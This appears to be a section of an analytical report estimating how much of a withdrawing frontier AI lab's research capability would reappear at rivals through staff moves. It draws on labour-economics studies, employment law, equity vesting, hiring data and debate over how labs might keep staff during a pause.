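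Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to find 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors with 13,350 similar inventors whose partners had lived. After eight years, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was down 15%.

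When an inventor died, the harm was mainly to close partners, and most of it came from the joint work the pair could no longer do. Inventors at the same firm who had never patented with the person who died suffered no comparable loss. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners become more valuable to each other as they finish projects together, and they reject the explanation that some pairs are simply well matched from the start. Pay fell much less than output, which suggests that salaries are a poor guide to how much is lost when a partnership breaks up.

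The 15% figure doesn't apply directly to a frontier lab. The median survivor had patented with only two people, so losing one mattered a lot. Someone who trains frontier models may work with dozens, so losing one should matter less. But if a whole staff scattered, each researcher would lose nearly all of their collaborators at once, and studies of single deaths can't measure that effect.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. Across 5,267 pairings of a co-author with one of these scientists, the co-authors' quality-adjusted publications fell by 5–8% and stayed down. The fall was steeper for co-authors who worked on similar topics to the scientist who died. It was only slightly larger for close and recent collaborators, and that difference was not statistically significant.

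Azoulay and colleagues think that co-authors who lost an eminent scientist lost a source of ideas more than help with the work. The eminent scientists had 47 co-authors each on average, so most co-authors probably had other people to work with, unlike an inventor with two partners.

When colleagues leave an AI lab, the remaining researchers could lose both their partners and their source of ideas. If a senior scientist left for a rival, people working on the same problems would lose the scientist's guidance, even if they had rarely run experiments together. They would also hear few of the scientist's later ideas, because frontier labs now publish much less. If a team left together, its members would keep both their partners and their source of ideas, and the old lab would bear the loss. If the staff scattered, only the people who followed the scientist to the same employer would keep that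 source.

A field can also gain from losing a leader. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after an eminent life scientist died, collaborators published less in the scientist's field, but outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to be highly cited. If AI works the same way, the withdrawal of a dominant lab could encourage others to try approaches it had overshadowed, and the field could move faster even if none of the lab's staff changed jobs.

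### Teams that move together and staffs that scatter

Inventors quite often keep their partners when they change employers. Jaravel and colleagues took teams that filed a patent in 2002 and looked at other patents their members filed between 1997 and 2007. About 30% of those other patents included another member of the same team. The share was still about 22% among patents that belonged to a different organisation, usually a different employer.

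The nearest parallel to a lab closing is *Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2024), which follows American inventors after their employers went bankrupt. The inventors produced fewer and less influential patents. Teams became less stable, and inventors who had relied on teamwork did worse than those who had worked more independently. The losses were smaller when an industrial company bought the business or when past collaborators moved together. An earlier version, summarised by ECGI, covered bankruptcies between 1980 and 2010.

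A bankrupt company may have neglected its research for years, so its inventors may already have been in decline. People leaving a lab that withdrew at the height of its success would be in better shape.

Moving as a group does not always work. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in February 1990, the head of its share business took 70 colleagues to County NatWest, the American securities arm of a British bank. Groysberg and colleagues report that most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there. Barclays, another British bank, hired 40 of Drexel's star analysts and salespeople through its investment arm. It lost money, replaced the executive in charge within a year and later asked many of the recruits to leave.

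Both banks were trying to buy their way into a business in which they were weak. *Can They Take It With Them?* suggests that stars should do worst at weak employers, and the example of Drexel's 70 suggests that bringing colleagues along may not be enough to compensate. The small group that founded Anthropic did much better at a company that started with no resources, but they ran it themselves and could raise more money as they went.

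### What the new employer gains

Research on learning by hiring measures the effect on the hiring company, and generally finds that companies become more productive by hiring people who learned their skills elsewhere. In a 2014 study of computing staff by Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt, companies that hired from firms that had invested heavily in information technology gained the equivalent of 20–30% of what those firms earned on their own investments.

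Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, applied the same method to AI. They searched about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and found some 1.2 million people whose job titles or descriptions mentioned AI skills. They then traced where 3,502 listed American companies had hired such people over the previous five years. Companies that hired from more AI-intensive employers had slightly higher sales than expected from their staff, capital and materials.

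If the AI intensity of the firms a company hires from doubled, its sales would be only about 0.35% higher. The equivalent effect for information technology is four to six times as large, but AI specialists made up about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with about 2% for computing staff. Allowing for this difference in numbers, Wang and colleagues judge the gain from AI hires to be two to three times the gain from IT hires.

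They also argue that the gain comes mainly from hiring people out of "flat" companies, which have few levels of management. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they measure flatness by dividing a company's staff by its number of management levels, and they count no more than 12 levels. A company with 100,000 employees will therefore always appear flatter than one with 1,000. The result may partly mean that recruits from large companies bring more with them.

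Cause and effect are uncertain too, because well-run companies may be better at attracting people from AI-intensive employers. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this, partly by using differences in how states enforce non-compete clauses, and still found a gain. But most of the companies they studied use AI rather than develop it, so the estimate is weak evidence of what a frontier lab learns from a competitor's staff.

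Research on portability shows how much ability the field as a whole would lose if a lab stopped, while research on learning by hiring shows whether a rival that hired its researchers would still be better off. Suppose a researcher's output is worth 100 at the old lab and 80 at the new one. Someone studying portability would record a loss of 20%, while someone studying the new employer would record a gain of 80, plus whatever the researcher taught colleagues.

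According to IESE, a Spanish business school, a study found that hiring a star analyst lowered the performance of the analysts already there. The stars took resources from their new colleagues, and the know-how they shared did not make up for the loss. The decline was larger when the recruit was more celebrated.

Share prices are consistent with this. Groysberg and colleagues found that a bank's shares fell by 0.74% on average when it announced hiring a star, which cost its investors about $24 million. Yet in *Can They Take it With Them?*, an earlier version of the 2008 paper, Groysberg and Nanda (2004) found that investors did not mark down banks that lost stars.

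The bank's share price can fall simply because it overpaid for a recruit who is still useful. Meta may have paid far too much for its researchers in 2025 and still built a better model sooner because of them. Only their effect on the model matters to the question of whether a pause would delay AI.

### Where frontier AI work may differ

Analysts are probably among the easiest professionals to move. They write reports under their own names, for clients who read several banks' research. Groysberg and Nanda make the same point and argue that if even analysts depend on their employers, people in most other occupations probably do too.

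Some of an AI researcher's ability seems to depend on resources that stay with the lab. To train a frontier model, researchers need thousands of chips, software the company has written to keep those chips working together, and colleagues who know how to repair both. Much of that software is specific to one kind of hardware. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, while OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia's GPUs, so an engineer who has spent years writing fast code for one would have to relearn a good deal for the other. A researcher who chooses which experiments to run would lose less by moving.

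However, the leading labs resemble each other more than most competitors do. They nearly all build on the Transformer, they use some of the same free software, and many of their senior people have worked at two or three of them. Moves between them would mostly fall in the table's "similar resources" row. AI coding tools may also help newcomers understand an unfamiliar codebase in days rather than months, although nobody has published a measurement of this for people changing labs.

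Two years is also a long time in AI, where a rival typically overtakes the leading model within two months. If researchers took as long as analysts to settle in, most of a withdrawing lab's staff would still be adjusting while several generations of models came out. Meta's recruits helped it build a competitive model in about 10 months, which suggests they settled in faster, though it doesn't show whether each was as productive as before.

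The number of arrivals could matter more than any of this. The analysts who kept up their performance went to banks with resources to spare. If a rival took in so many people that each researcher's share of its chips halved, even moving to the world's best-equipped lab would start to resemble moving from a big bank to a small one. The rival's existing staff would have fewer chips too, like the analysts who lost resources to a star.

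All these measurements miss some of the knowledge a researcher carries. A bank that hires an analyst learns few secrets, because the analyst's past reports are public. But an AI researcher's memory of failed experiments can help a new employer even if the researcher never does good work again. Such knowledge also goes out of date quickly, which is why an employer might pay a departing researcher to stay at home for a few months.

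### Non-compete clauses

California does not let employers stop departing staff from joining a rival. Its business code voids any contract that bars a person from practising a lawful profession, a rule that dates from 1872. Since 2024 the state has also treated such clauses as unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so most of their staff could leave and start at a rival immediately.

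Teams are nearly as free to move as individuals. Since a 2018 appeal ruling, California courts have mostly refused to enforce clauses that bar departing employees from recruiting former colleagues. Employees still owe the company a duty of loyalty while employed, so they can be sued for organising a mass departure before they leave. The main exception is that someone who sells a business, or their shares in it, can be held to a promise not to compete with the buyer, which gives a large company some hold over the founders of a start-up it buys.

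Wang and colleagues cite research that credits California's rule with increasing job moves in the computer industry and helping Silicon Valley form. They also cite an estimate that executives with a non-compete clause have annual turnover about 1.8% lower than others. If that is typical, such clauses do little to keep people from leaving, and their main effect on AI would be to delay the start of the next job.

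In Britain, courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. The press reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using clauses of six months for some of its London staff and up to a year for some senior researchers, who were paid while they waited. Such a clause delayed John Jumper's start at Anthropic. A year's wait would make a researcher's knowledge of current experiments much less valuable to a rival, but would reduce their general skill only a little.

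If DeepMind itself withdrew, these clauses could delay its staff's moves to other labs by up to a year, provided it kept paying them and was willing to go to court. Under a long-standing British rule, an employer that dismisses staff in breach of their contracts usually can't hold them to such clauses. A researcher might also argue that a lab that had given up building frontier models had no business left for the clause to protect. DeepMind could reply that it still sold its existing models, but its case would be weaker than that of a lab still competing.

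### Trade secrets

In California as elsewhere, trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep private, including code, training data and sometimes the knowledge that a method does not work. It restricts what departing employees may take and use, but rarely stops them from accepting a new job. California's courts reject the argument that an employee who knows secrets will inevitably use them at a competitor. A 2016 federal law likewise prohibits judges from barring people from a new job merely because of what they know.

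In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The next month xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI's staff to get its secrets.

In February 2026 Lin dismissed that second complaint but allowed xAI to file a revised one. She ruled that xAI had described what some of its former employees did, but had not given facts to show that OpenAI encouraged them to take anything or used what they took. The ruling makes it hard to sue a rival just for hiring several people from one lab in a short time. It is much easier to stop an individual who downloads files on the way out.

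A withdrawing lab could therefore use the courts to keep its code and data from competitors, if it kept good records of who had copied what. It would find it very hard to prove that someone had used a remembered result. An employee who remembers that a certain setting ruined a training run can avoid that setting at a new lab without mentioning it, and may not even realize they are doing so.

### Shares that vest over time

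Money does more than the law to keep researchers where they are. AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares, which usually vest in instalments over about four years. Anyone who leaves early forfeits the remaining instalments. Most companies add new grants every year, so a valued employee always has unvested shares to lose.

Suppose a lab promises a researcher shares worth $4 million, a quarter of them each year. After one year, the researcher would lose $3 million by leaving, at the original share price. If the price has tripled, the loss is $9 million, and a rival would have to offer about that much to make up for it. If the lab has withdrawn and the price has fallen to a fifth of its original level, the loss is only $600,000, which a good signing bonus would cover.

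Options give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price. If the share price fell below that, the options would be worthless unless the price recovered, and employees paid in them could lose any financial reason to stay.

Vested shares give people no reason to stay, because they keep the shares when they leave. Competition for staff had also weakened vesting as a reason to stay before any lab stopped. Besides the shorter schedules at Google and Meta, OpenAI reportedly dropped its six-month vesting minimum for new employees in December 2025. Someone who owns shares after a few weeks has less reason to stay to see what a lab does after it announces a pause.

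A lab that planned to stop could replace shares with cash, paid in instalments to people who stayed. Paying 1,000 researchers $5 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share offering would cover that for about 16 years, if the company spent nothing else and its shareholders allowed it. In California, the lab probably couldn't pay former employees on condition that they avoided competitors, because courts there have treated such conditions as non-compete clauses. It would have to keep researchers on its payroll and give them work they were willing to do.

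## How much of a withdrawing lab's capability would reappear at its rivals

The people in the earlier cases were mostly founders and famous researchers, so their choices are a poor guide to what several thousand of their colleagues would do. Counts of job moves across the market cover far more people, but nearly all of those people left labs that were still training new models.

### Where people go when they leave a lab

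Zeki Data has the best count for frontier labs. It followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at 10 companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. Nolan reports that 25% of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60%. The other 40% presumably include some who joined Microsoft, Mistral or another developer of large models, so the share who went to a competitor is probably somewhat higher. But some of the 60% may now work on products or safety rather than on building better models.

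Zeki left out managers and executives, so its count would miss someone like Jasjit Sekhon. He moved to Anthropic in November 2026 after about eight months as DeepMind's chief strategy officer, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 核心高管再出走，首席战略官跳槽 Anthropic*. There are few such people, but they often decide which models a lab trains.

DeepMind's staff also now have more employers to choose from. By Zeki's count, the lab made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23 but 18.6% three years later. Mistral and Anthropic gained the most. If DeepMind withdrew now, many of its London researchers could join a competitor without moving to California.

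SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many people were still at a company two years after joining it. The table shows its results beside Zeki's ratios of hires to departures, which are for the third quarter of 2026 at DeepMind and for 2025 at the other companies. DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the spring of 2023.

| Company | Hires for each departure | Still there after two years | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
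|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 80% | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 67% | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 64% | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | 78% | 27% |

Meta's 64% covers the whole company, because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page.

The two sources agree fairly well on how many people leave. If Anthropic's research staff grow by 152% a year and it hires 22 people for each one it loses, it must lose about 7% of its starting headcount in a year. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21%. SignalFire's figures imply yearly losses of about 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. The comparison is rough because Zeki's growth rates are averages over several years, but it suggests that a frontier lab that is still operating loses between 7% and 21% of its people a year. Several times as many would have to leave for most of a lab's capability to reach its rivals.

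### Why ratios between labs mislead

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Part of the gap could come from the sizes of the companies, so these ratios may overstate how much engineers prefer Anthropic.

Suppose one lab has 3,000 engineers and another has 500, and 2% of each lab's engineers move to the other in a year. Sixty people go one way and 10 go the other, a ratio of 6 to 1, although engineers at both labs were equally likely to switch. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic and SignalFire compared raw numbers, the 8-to-1 ratio would mean that an OpenAI engineer was only twice as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. SignalFire doesn't explain whether it corrected for size, but its statement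 that DeepMind's "larger, tenured team is ripe for movement" suggests that it didn't.

Growth distorts the ratio of hires to departures in a similar way. Two labs of 1,000 people might each lose 100 in a year. If one hires 200 people and the other 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22, although both lost the same share of their staff. The ratio also depends on which employees are counted. In SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), which covers engineers of all kinds, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were hiring engineers only two to three times as fast as they were losing them.

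SignalFire has also said that 95% of people offered a job at Anthropic accept. That figure doesn't depend on the size of either lab, but people who don't want to work at Anthropic rarely apply. It also doesn't show where Anthropic's own staff would go.

### The concentration of AI hiring

A much larger study found that AI hiring among listed companies became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 535 million employment records, covering every kind of job in 58 countries. It identifies AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for 213 terms, then counts moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of hiring companies made 55.8% of the AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022.

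That is weaker support than it may seem for the idea that a withdrawing lab's staff would end up at a few big employers. The top tenth made about 83% of hires in other jobs throughout the period, so AI hiring was becoming more like hiring in general. The top tenth also includes many companies, since the American AI network alone had more than 2,000 in 2022. Its ten most central members included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors.

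The study can't show what happened between frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, so a researcher who left Google for either one does not appear in the data. Li and colleagues stopped at 2022 because the records of job moves are less complete after that, so they also missed nearly all the hiring that followed ChatGPT.

They found that about 27% of the best-connected tenth of companies in the American AI network dropped out of that group each year, compared with under 10% in the network for other jobs. The company that gained most from a withdrawal might therefore not be the strongest rival at the time. Meta, for example, had stalled but within months became the main recruiter of OpenAI's researchers.

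### An estimate in four steps

Capability transfer can be estimated by multiplying four fractions:

capability transfer = share of staff who leave × share of leavers who join frontier rivals × portability × absorption

Suppose a withdrawing lab has 1,000 researchers, 80% of them leave, and 60% of those who leave join rival frontier labs. That makes 480 people. If each is half as effective as before, together they do the work of 240. If the rivals have enough chips, teams and open roles to use 70% of that, they gain the equivalent of 168 researchers, or about 17% of the withdrawing lab's original research capability.

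| Fraction | Low | Central | High | Result if only this fraction changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who leave | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 11–20% |
| Share of leavers who join frontier rivals | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 11–25% |
| Portability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10–27% |
| Absorption | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 12–22% |
| All four together | 3% | 17% | 62% | |

The 0.6 is the only figure based on a count, and Zeki made that count at DeepMind, which stayed open. People who leave an open lab have usually found something they prefer. After a withdrawal, many would be looking for work unexpectedly, and the share who chose a rival could be higher or lower. The small samples from the earlier cases fall on both sides of 0.6. Half of the 14 researchers traced from Uber joined a frontier lab, as did seven of the eight from Thinking Machines.

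The other three numbers are guesses. The 0.8 for leavers assumes that the lab's shares have collapsed and that it offers little interesting work. Few people are known to have left OpenAI or Anthropic because of the 2026 pauses, so a lab that kept its staff well paid and busy might lose far fewer of them. The high value for portability matches the roughly 20% drop in performance among star analysts who changed banks. The central value is lower because frontier researchers leave behind more specialised tools, and would lose most of their working partnerships if the staff scattered.

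Absorption is perhaps the hardest to guess. Zeki's growth rates suggest that rivals could take in many people. A lab with 2,000 researchers that grew by 97% in a year would add 480 in about three months. But a lab growing that fast would have filled most of those posts anyway. If it hires a withdrawing lab's researcher instead of a good candidate from elsewhere, it gains only the difference between what the two would contribute, and the other candidate takes a job somewhere else.

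Anthropic's hiring shows which people a rival would want. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of junior staff among its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). By August, its staff's AI agents were running for six times as many hours as the staff worked. Employees said checking the agents' results had become a serious limit, and in some teams reading everything Claude produced could have taken more than half the working week. If other labs are in the same position, they could probably use a few hundred people with good judgement straight away but would have little use for a withdrawing lab's junior engineers. Anthropic cautions that it was also growing and reorganising, so AI may not be the only reason it hired fewer juniors.

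The formula also leaves out chips, code and model weights, so the 17% is only the share of the staff's contribution that would reappear. The share of the whole lab's capability would be smaller unless a rival also licensed the lab's technology or took over its chips.

### How the four fractions affect each other

If the four fractions were independent, a result near 62% would be very unlikely, since all of them would have to be high at once. Even for a 50% transfer, they would have to average about 0.84. But several circumstances would raise or lower them together.

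A licence-and-hire deal would transfer more of a lab's capability, because most of the staff would go to one rival, keep their colleagues and some of their code, and have jobs waiting for them. Microsoft's deal with Inflection came close to this, although Microsoft then had little reason to use the team on a frontier model. Signs of danger in the lab's own model would probably reduce the share of staff who join rivals and make those who do less likely to join the same one.

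Limits on how many researchers rivals could absorb would partly offset the other factors. If the rivals together had useful work for the equivalent of only 200 arrivals, it would make little difference whether 400 or 900 people applied, except that the rivals could be choosier with more applicants.

Estimates based on headcount are unreliable because rivals choose whom to hire. If 100 senior people account for half of a 1,000-person lab's capability, and 90 of them join rivals along with 360 of the other 900, the rivals get 45% of the staff but 65% of the capability. Recruiters would go after those 100 first, so a headcount would understate the transfer. It would overstate the transfer if the most senior people were rich enough to retire, or supported the decision to withdraw strongly enough to stay.

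### Why 17% does not give the length of a delay

The estimate gives a share of one lab's ability, but the delay also depends on how far behind the rivals are and how the arrivals divide among them. In the earlier example, the leader would reach some level of capability in 12 months and its nearest rival in 18, so the delay would be six months if the leader withdrew and nobody moved. Suppose the two labs are the same size and a lab's speed rises in proportion to its research staff. The second assumption makes the staff argument look stronger than it is, because the new arrivals would have to share the rival's existing chips.

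| Capability transfer | Delay if everyone joins the nearest rival | Delay if they split equally among three rivals of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.5 months | 5.8 months |
| 17% | 3.4 months | 5.0 months |
| 62% | None; the rival arrives about four weeks sooner than the leader would have | 2.9 months |

The same 17% gain in speed could also eliminate the delay if the nearest rival were only two months behind, because the rival would then arrive at about the time the leader would have. But in that case the delay would have been at most two months even if no researchers had moved. Leading models now usually hold first place for about seven weeks, so a lone withdrawal would probably cause little delay more because rivals are close behind than because researchers move to them.

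These dates don't account for the fact that fewer people would be working on frontier models in the years after a withdrawal. If the lab had done a fifth of all frontier research and 17% of its staff's contribution reappeared elsewhere, the field would have lost about a sixth of its research effort. Progress might then fall about two months further behind each year, or about one month if 62% reappeared. The real loss would probably be smaller, because labs repeat much of each other's work and rivals would train newcomers.

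### Whether the staff could be kept

The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* gives the best-developed version of the staff argument. It concerns labs that promise to pause if their models become too dangerous. The people who train frontier models often have the highest status and longest service in a lab, so they can rally colleagues against a pause, and they know things that would speed up a competitor. A lab that expects to lose them has a strong reason never to pause, and labs that pause anyway would lose staff to labs that don't.

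The post recommends preparing for this long before a pause. A lab could warn staff when a pause was likely within a year, perhaps by running an internal betting market. It could also keep an up-to-date plan for reorganising its teams and offer unhappy researchers several years of paid leave. Commenters suggested paying people mainly in money that would hold its value, rather than in a share of future profits, and agreeing on a "pause role" with each employee in advance.

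One of them thought a reorganisation would be easier than it sounds. People who keep servers running or clean data can do much the same work whatever the lab uses it for, so only a fairly small group of researchers would need entirely new projects. Anthropic's temporary transfer of product engineers in 2026 partly supports this, although those engineers knew they would return.

Another commenter answered that a lab that pauses is giving up its lead, and would be foolish to spend its billions paying people not to work on capabilities. The commenter added that experienced researchers are scarce only because few people have had access to large clusters of chips. Tens of thousands more could learn if there were demand for them, so keeping a lab's staff off the market would gain only a few years. This is a good objection to paying people to stay, but it also weakens the claim that their movement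 matters, because rivals don't need them very much if newcomers can replace them that easily.

AI systems could eventually replace a withdrawing lab's researchers. In the future that Anthropic considers most extreme, where AI systems design their own successors, the pace of progress would depend almost entirely on computing power. The lab's chips would then matter far more to its competitors than its former employees would.

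### Whether cautious staff would refuse

Some researchers would refuse to join a rival on principle. Jacob Coxon gave up frontier work, and "Pacing the Frontier" had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of July, according to Axios. If such refusals cut the share of leavers who joined a rival from 60% to 40%, the central estimate would drop from 17% to 11%.

However, safety-minded people who left a lab have often gone to rivals, reasoning that if others will build frontier models anyway, someone careful should work on them. A withdrawal would strengthen that argument because the remaining labs would have one fewer cautious competitor.

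Fast growth may also have diluted the group most likely to refuse. If Anthropic's research staff is growing by 152% a year, about 60% of them have been there for less than 12 months. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei was worried about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. Recent arrivals aren't necessarily less principled, and Coxon had been there for only four months. But Holden Karnofsky has said that many of Anthropic's best people came to pay the "safety tax", and such people may make up a smaller share of the company each year.

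The strongest argument that much of the capability would not reappear at rivals is that staff would know why their lab had stopped. Researchers who have joined rivals so far left labs that were in effect treating the work as safe enough to continue. Nobody has yet had to choose after their own employer concluded that it wasn't. A clear explanation with evidence from the lab's own models might persuade many staff who would ignore an open letter, but if managers gave vague reasons, they could easily conclude that the company was just in trouble.

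### Who would leave first

The people who most want to build powerful AI would probably leave a withdrawing lab within weeks, while those with doubts would take longer to decide. An estimate of the transfer based on the first departures would therefore be too high. Rivals would gain ambitious people, and the most cautious would remain at a lab that no longer built anything. Critics of a lone withdrawal fear that the remaining companies would then become less careful.

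Anthropic gives a related reason in its scaling policy, that responsible developers that paused would lose their ability to do safety research. This is only partly true, because a lab that stopped training could keep studying the models it already had, with several hundred experienced people free to do so. Its research would become less relevant as rivals' models surpassed its own, unless the rivals gave it access to them.

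A rival's culture would not necessarily get worse either, because the cautious people who did join could object to risky decisions from the inside. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that this pressure works because companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. But these researchers would also make the rival more capable, so someone who thinks frontier work should stop would still count them as part of the capability transfer, even if they joined to make the rival safer.

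This is pure speculation for now, but the withdrawal might also make staff at the other labs uneasy. Some might resign, or ask their managers why a competitor had concluded that the work was too dangerous. The four fractions don't include this effect, which would reduce the rivals' gain, perhaps by more than the cautious staff's refusals would.

### What other labs and governments might do

People who favour one lab withdrawing alone mostly argue that it would influence others. A company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars because it thought its product could kill everyone would be hard to ignore. Competitors that say they would slow down if others did would have to explain why they were continuing, and governments might regulate sooner.

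Anthropic doubts that pausing alone would achieve much, but expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Checking would be hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A company that secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead.

Anthropic's experience is the closest thing to a test. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company had hoped that its original policy would encourage other companies and governments to require similar safeguards. By Anthropic's account, that policy applied regardless of what other developers did, until the company rewrote it in 2026. GovAI notes that the old version also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause.

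This is weak evidence about a withdrawal, though. A company that adopts its own safety rules while selling better models every few months gives its competitors little reason to stop. One that closed its largest source of future income would send a much more expensive signal. But unless the company was plainly thriving, many people would assume that it had run out of money or fallen behind and was claiming caution as the reason.

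Where the staff went would affect how convincing the signal was. If most of the lab's researchers joined OpenAI within a month, a minister could reasonably conclude that the people who knew the technology best didn't think it was too dangerous to build. If most of them stayed, or publicly turned down large offers, the company's explanation would be much easier to believe. Paying to keep staff could therefore strengthen the signal as well as limit capability transfer.

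Governments might also intervene. A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* expected states to nationalise the labs once AI became militarily decisive, and to forbid researchers from emigrating or working for anyone else. The staff of a lab that had withdrawn might then end up building frontier models again for the government, whether or not they wanted to. Another commenter thought the United States might prefer an enforceable international pause, as long as it kept a slight lead.
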